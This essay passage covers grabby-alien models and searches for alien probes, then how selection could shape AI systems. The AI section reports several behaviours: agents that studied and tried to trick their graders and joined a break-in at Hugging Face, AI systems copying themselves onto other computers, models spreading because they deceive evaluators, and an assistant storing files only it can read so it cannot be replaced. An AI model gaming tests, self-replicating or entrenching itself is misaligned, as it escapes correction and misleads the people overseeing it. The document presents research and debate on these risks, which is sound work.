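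The researchers estimate $n$ from the Earth's history, since hard steps that all happen within a planet's habitable period tend to be evenly spaced. The Earth is habitable for about 5.4 billion years, so $n$ steps would leave gaps of about $5.4/(n+1)$ billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12.5 steps. About 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests 3.9. After further adjustments, the researchers use 6 as a middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

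With $n = 6$, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing advanced life. Many small stars will far outlive the Sun, so nearly all advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and his colleagues explain humanity's early arrival by arguing that grabby civilisations will soon occupy the empty places, so a species like ours has to appear before that happens.

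The high speed follows from comparing when the colonists and their light would reach us. If a civilisation starts a billion light years away and expands at half the speed of light, its light reaches us a billion years before its colonists do (ignoring the expansion of the universe). At 90% of the speed of light, the gap is only about 110 million years. We are therefore unlikely to live in the short period when fast expanders are visible but have not yet arrived.

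Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, including the hard-steps model, which Kipping notes other researchers have forcefully challenged. Hanson and colleagues also use the fact that we see no aliens to estimate how fast these civilisations expand, so the empty sky can't count as a successful prediction. But the model does show that many civilisations could be expanding even though we see none.

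### What the searches have found

A civilisation that used most of its star's light would have to give off heat, which astronomers could detect as infrared radiation. Hanson describes a 1997 survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that matter at roughly room temperature was intercepting less than 1% of each star's light. Radio astronomers also listened to 209 such stars and heard no signal as strong as that of the most powerful transmitter on Earth.

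The infrared result is good evidence that nobody has converted all the matter in our neighbourhood, but much weaker evidence about rare projects. If 1% of stars like the Sun had large structures around them, a survey of 230 such stars would have about a 10% chance of including none with a structure. The colonists in Hanson's 1998 model would not stay to build such structures, so they could have passed through without the survey detecting them.

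Searches near Earth have also found nothing, but they have covered little. In the early 1980s, Robert Freitas looked for alien probes at points near the Earth and Moon where an object needs little fuel to stay in place. Centauri Dreams suggests using AI models to examine detailed images of the Moon, since such models have already found debris from human missions there. The astronomer Ćirković argues that looking for large engineering projects should be a central part of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, especially as the traditional approach has failed so far. In June 2026, Kipping said that researchers had still covered only a small part of the sky and of the possible signals.

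### Nobody there, or nobody expanding

Wiley estimates the number of probes that should have reached our solar system by multiplying four quantities:

$$N = N_s \times f_r \times n_r \times G_r$$

$N_s$ is the number of societies that have ever existed in the galaxy, including colonies, and $f_r$ is the fraction of them that launch self-replicating probes. $n_r$ is the number of missions each of those societies launches, and $G_r$ is the share of the galaxy that each mission reaches. Wiley's guesses give between 100 and 100 billion probes, a result he calls absurd. Either at least one of the guesses must be far too high, or the probes are here but undetected.

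We cannot tell from the absence of probes which guess is wrong. The average number of launching societies is 0.1 if there is one other society with a 10% chance of launching probes, and also if there are 100,000 societies with a one-in-a-million chance each. Intelligence is rare in the first case, and almost no intelligent society launches probes in the second, but the solar system would probably look the same in both.

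Even our own existence is biased evidence of how full the universe is. If observers like us can't arise in places that colonists have taken over, we were bound to find ourselves in an empty place, whether colonists had filled 1% of the universe or 99%. Some philosophers think we should still favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Kipping calculates that this would favour a universe about 63% full, if civilisations appear in proportion to launches. The number of civilisations peaks there because more launches produce more civilisations but also leave less room for new ones. Other philosophers reject this way of weighting hypotheses.

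Finding a civilisation that stayed at home would be much more informative. Hanson and his colleagues calculate that we should expect at least one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations become grabby. A single radio signal from a nearby planet, or the ruins of a city there, would therefore be strong evidence that intelligent beings rarely expand, but it would not show whether they chose not to or died before they could.

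## What selection favours among AI systems

Companies already run vast numbers of copies of AI systems, and they keep and develop the systems that do well. What spreads depends on how a system comes to have many copies. People might copy it because it is useful or because it only seems useful, or it might copy itself without anyone's permission.

### What people copy

Natural selection needs variants that pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, see these conditions emerging in AI. Training produces differences between models. Traits are passed on when a company deploys more copies of a model or trains a new model to imitate an old one. Models also compete for computing power, money and attention, and all of this can happen without any model wanting to reproduce.

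The unit of heredity is harder to identify. Two copies of a released model have identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have access to. If a company trains its next model from scratch, that model may inherit its predecessor's data and training methods but none of its weights. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Such selection can spread a design without producing systems that try to survive. But the designs that spread may be ones that please people without being good for them, and Heylighen expects language models to flatter users for a similar reason.

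The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects selection to favour much worse traits than flattery. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply by critics, summarises the argument of his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* as follows. AI systems evolve by natural selection because the market constantly removes unsuccessful ones and keeps the best. Natural selection tends to produce selfish, deceptive and dominant creatures, so we should expect AI systems to become like that too. "Selfish" here describes a system's behaviour and doesn't imply that it has feelings. For example, an AI office assistant that stored a company's files in a form only it could read would be hard to replace, and might outlast a more helpful rival.

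In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept the first half of the argument but reject the second. They point out that the three conditions are a bare minimum, and that cases of natural selection differ in other ways, such as how faithfully variants copy themselves and how smoothly fitness changes when a variant changes a little. The more intelligent agents direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. Dog breeders, for example, choose the parents and have often chosen docile ones. Boudry and Friederich think that companies and their customers do much the same with AI, so even ruthless competition need not favour selfishness. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could pose a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

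This moves the argument from whether AI evolves to who decides which systems reproduce. The problem of the office assistant remains, though, because a company that would lose its files by cancelling the assistant might keep paying for it only for that reason.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, spring 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Tierra, an early system of evolving computer programs, is an ecosystem scenario. Its programs compete for memory and processing time, and they have evolved into parasites and parasites of parasites, although nobody selected for parasitism.

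Müller and his colleagues believe that AI development is moving towards the second kind. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding program from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version works better. Because the programs improve at coding, they also improve at changing themselves. Boudry argued in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that AI is further from this than they suggest. In another essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he objects that humans set the coding tests and therefore still determine which programs reproduce.

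The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence weakens human control. Müller and his colleagues note that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which have little to do with how easy an animal is to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and we can control animals because we have more of it than they do. Boudry answers that developers have improved chess computers for decades without making them any harder to control. This is a good reply to the claim that a desire to dominate comes with ability, but a weaker one to the worry that ability alone makes a system harder to control. A horse that learned to open gates would be harder to keep in a field even if it were no more eager to leave, but getting better at chess doesn't give a computer a way to escape control.

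Müller and his colleagues add that no single breeder is in charge. A company may select for docility, but social media platforms may then select for systems that hold people's attention, and criminals for systems that evade filters. Boudry replies that medieval farmers and dog owners didn't coordinate either, and that their varied tastes produced many breeds instead of one dangerous type. He compares an AI system bred to hold attention to a cigarette designed to be addictive, where the harm comes from people who want profits. This comparison may show who is to blame, but a system that is good at evading filters is dangerous whoever bred it. Human control over reproduction therefore guarantees safety only if the humans in control want safe systems.

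Breeders of AI must also be able to recognise safe systems. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders of complex AI can judge only what a system does, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a system fails badly once in a million uses. A test of 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures. Boudry grants that this is a risk, and says that dog breeders also knew nothing about genes until recently. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a fault in a widely used AI system, unlike a fault in one dog, can appear in millions of homes on the same day.

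### How close AI is to going feral

In their reply, the researchers also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. For selection to take over, the copies would have to find computing power and avoid deletion, and pass on differences that affect how well they do both.

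If that happened, attempts to remove them could make the problem worse. Müller and his colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose that 100 copies in a million can survive a purge that deletes 99.9% of the rest. After one purge, about 1,000 ordinary copies and 100 resistant ones remain, so the resistant share rises from 0.01% to 9%. If the population grows back in the same proportions, a second purge raises the resistant share to 99%.

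Boudry accepts this and thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, through accident or malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AI hunting the feral kind. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He acknowledges that humans wiped out several species of large animals, but considers this exception a poor guide because those animals had no clever allies, whereas we would have AI on our side. His optimism therefore depends on the domesticated systems being capable and trustworthy.

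Müller and his colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", a reference to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while people have controlled the reproduction of AI from the beginning. Müller's group answered that their comparison was about prevention, since people knew how new diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious harm. Boudry replied that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels.

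In practice, Boudry and Müller's group are closer than the argument suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and his colleagues go much further and want human control over AI reproduction to be central, absolute and complete, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurements. They propose assessing whether the system around a model can evolve, as well as what the model can do.

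### When AI systems design their successors

A dog breeder chooses among puppies that differ from their parents in small, random ways, but an AI system that designs its own successor could change almost everything at once. Harris therefore replaces the random mutations of ordinary evolutionary theory with a tree of programs in which no program appears twice. Each program designs one or more possible successors, with a fixed probability for each, and those successors design others. Humans can't control what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power its successors get, and that amount is the program's fitness.

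In such a tree, a program's own fitness can be a poor guide to how its family will grow. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The table shows each family's computing power, starting from one unit.

| Generation | A's family | B's family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
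| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 |

Harris measures long-term success by the lineage exponent:

$$g = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z(s)^{1/s}$$

$Z(s)$ is the size of the family after $s$ generations, so $g$ is its long-run average growth factor per generation, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. When these limits exist, any family whose $g$ is lower than the whole population's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of it. Selection in this model therefore favours programs whose descendants are good at designing successful descendants. This is close to creating better intelligences, one of Hutter's activities.

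Harris proves, however, that fitness doesn't have to rise. If every program designs only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, fitness falls forever because there are no alternatives to select from. Even when every program has some minimum chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can keep rising and falling.

Under a stronger condition, average fitness is guaranteed to rise towards the highest value that the tree can reach, and nearly all programs end up close to it. The condition is that every program has at least some fixed chance, however small, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which from then on produces only identical copies. Fitness must also have an upper limit. If a fit program designs less fit successors, its locked copies keep multiplying at the old rate and eventually outnumber all programs that multiply more slowly.

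The backup can shrink the share of programs that design anything new, because locked copies never do. Suppose that every program has a fitness of 2 and that a tenth of each unlocked program's offspring are locked copies. The unlocked share then falls by a tenth every generation and is below 1% after 44 generations. Harris proves that locked programs always take over when fitness has a limit. Selection would then produce a population made up mostly of excellent programs that only replicate, with a shrinking minority that design new ones.

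Without a limit on fitness, a new program can have so many offspring that they vastly outnumber all the older locked lines. If most of those offspring are useless, a large share of the population may be useless at any given time, even while average fitness becomes enormous. High fitness doesn't guarantee safety, with or without a limit, because one bad program might cause a catastrophe even if almost all the others were good.

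### Whether deception spreads

Boudry thinks that language models have no interests of their own. He argues that a deployed model's success at deceiving people has no effect on its future copies. He adds that developers retrain a model when they notice it behaving deceptively, so selection works against deception.

Harris models what would happen if deception did increase a program's fitness. He assumes fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving the people who judge the program, and that programs inherit the two independently. With locked copies and a limit on fitness, selection drives both parts to their maximum. If ability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, a fully able and fully deceptive line grows by a factor of 13 per generation, and an equally able but honest one by 10. If the two lines start at the same size, the deceptive line is almost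 14 times as large as the honest one after ten generations.

The result depends on deception using up no ability. If each unit gained from deception used up two units of ability, the most deceptive program would score only 4 + 3 = 7, and the honest program would win with 10. The theorem also doesn't establish how much deception contributes to fitness in reality.

Even if Boudry's point about retraining is right, it is not fully reassuring, because developers can only reject the deception they notice. Suppose that out of 100 candidate models, 80 are honest, 15 deceive clumsily and 5 deceive so well that nobody notices. If developers reject the clumsy ones, deceivers fall from 20% of the candidates to about 6% of those that remain. This is an improvement, but nobody can detect the deceivers that are left. If their deception also makes them look slightly better than the honest models, their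 share will grow from then on.

Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement to decide which programs reproduce, so that programs can't succeed by charming people. He concedes that a program might still learn to get a high score without doing the task properly. Lo and Zhao describe a case from 2026 in which OpenAI was evaluating the abilities of about 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity went into studying the grading system and trying to trick or alter it. Roughly 700 also joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had not evolved to do this over generations, but the case shows that AI systems can attack automatic tests.

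### When helping people pays

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao test this idea with a mathematical model in which humans and AI systems affect each other's numbers. They find that dependence alone does not ensure kind treatment. If AI systems make people richer, and richer people build more AI systems of every kind, the unhelpful systems benefit as much as the helpful ones without giving up anything to help.

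In the model, the copies in an AI lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all. Each copy either uses part of its output to provide a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or uses all of it to replicate. After a failure, humans try to restore the copies that helped them. Helping therefore works like insurance, because it slows replication in normal times but can save the lineage after a failure.

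If humans reward helpful systems only by restoring them, selection favours helping in this share of cases:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1} - \frac{(1-p)\,k}{2s-1}$$

If the result is negative, the share is zero, and if it is above 1, the share is 1. $p$ is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, and $c$ is the fraction of output lost by helping. Humans restore a helpful copy with probability $s$ and an unhelpful one with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is more than one half. $k$ is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of the humans' ability to restore it. The table assumes that failures happen in 2% of generations and that helping reduces output by 10%.

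| Humans' accuracy ($s$) | AI's own repair ability ($k$) | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0% |

Helpfulness survives if one of the two conditions is moderately weak, but not if both are. If an AI lineage can devote output either to helping people or to its own repair systems, selection favours whichever protects it more, so a small improvement in repair technology could end all the helping at once. This suggests that evolution would favour self-sufficiency, another of Hutter's activities, though not *maximum* self-sufficiency. In the model, the best share of output to devote to self-repair is never more than the chance of a failure, so a lineage facing failures in 2% of generations would devote at most 2%.

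Humans may also stop checking which AI systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and people who never check still enjoy the benefits. Even if some helpfulness survives, it may not be enough for us. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, selection keeps 20% of AI behaviour helpful when people need 32%. The human population shrinks, but these AI systems can't repair themselves, so they collapse too and humans recover. When the systems can repair themselves, the outcome may depend on luck. In 52% of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened, helpfulness reached the level humans needed within ten human generations.

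These percentages are illustrative, since Lo and Zhao chose the numbers and assumed that all unhelpful activity harms people. The most pessimistic results also assume that people give helpful systems no extra reward in normal times, whereas customers already pay for useful AI. In the fuller version of the model, selection makes *all* behaviour helpful if such rewards make up for what systems lose by helping. If people identify helpful systems with 90% accuracy and helping lowers a system's output by 10%, rewards worth an eighth of its normal output would be enough. This fairly describes Boudry's domestication, and it lasts as long as people control the rewards and can tell which systems deserve them. Lo and Zhao add that if people judge badly, harsh penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply.

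### A market for arithmetic

Most of this debate has relied on theory and analogy, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents evolved under controlled conditions. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In every round, all 20 got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

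Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, wrong answers brought no fine, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) it produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" to create a replacement. The new agent inherited only the rewritten prompt.

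Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about the payment rules. The agents had no memory and received no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they couldn't plan for the market or deliberately adapt to it.

The researchers also ran a neutral version without money. Each round, they removed two random agents and replaced them with altered copies of other random agents. This measured how rewriting alone changes prompts, which, in terms of the Price equation, separates the effect of imperfect inheritance from that of selection. They ran each version ten times.

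| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Output charged for | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain why the markets diverged. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market and use no more than 100 tokens in the second. In either market, the average starting agent would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds. The model needed to write out its working to get these problems right, and accuracy and output length had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents. The surviving prompts included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" in the first market, which imposed fines, and "You are a silent calculator" in the second, which charged for output. In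 eight of the ten runs of the second market, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, to 67%, but with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant and may have been chance. Or rewriting may tend to produce prompts that encourage more careful work, in which case selection caused only part of the rise to 94%. Accuracy under selection still ended significantly higher than in the neutral version, but the number of tokens did not. In the other market, both accuracy and output ended significantly below the neutral level, so selection must have caused those falls.

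In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* short answers in the second market and selection *of* wrong ones, since nobody rewarded mistakes. Similarly, breeders who chose bulldogs for their flat faces did not intend to produce dogs that struggle to breathe. The experiment supports Boudry's view that human criteria shape what evolves, but it also shows that domestication can go badly when the criteria leave something out.

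No agent in the experiment pursued its own interests, so the collapse in accuracy is a small example of harm without selfishness. *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, a 2026 paper by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, makes the broader point in its title. The collapse also shows that selection has no general tendency to favour competence. The same procedure, starting with the same model and prompt, made one population much better at arithmetic and the other much worse, without the agents in either being aware of it.

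The experiment was deliberately simple, with one model and one type of problem. The researchers adjusted some settings after a pilot. The agents couldn't trade, communicate or copy themselves, so the results are only weak evidence about feral AI. One market fined mistakes and the other charged for output, so they differed in two ways at once. A market that did both might have produced agents that were accurate and fairly brief.

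Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends on the model as well as the rules. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents played a game about giving to others. The more successful half survived each of ten generations. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those based on GPT-4o. The agents knew the rules, so strategy as well as selection could have affected the result.

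In real markets, customers usually pay for output, and whether they also penalise mistakes depends on whether they can spot them. A programmer notices when code doesn't run, but someone who asks for a summary of a 300-page report may never find out what it left out, and may well prefer the cheaper model.
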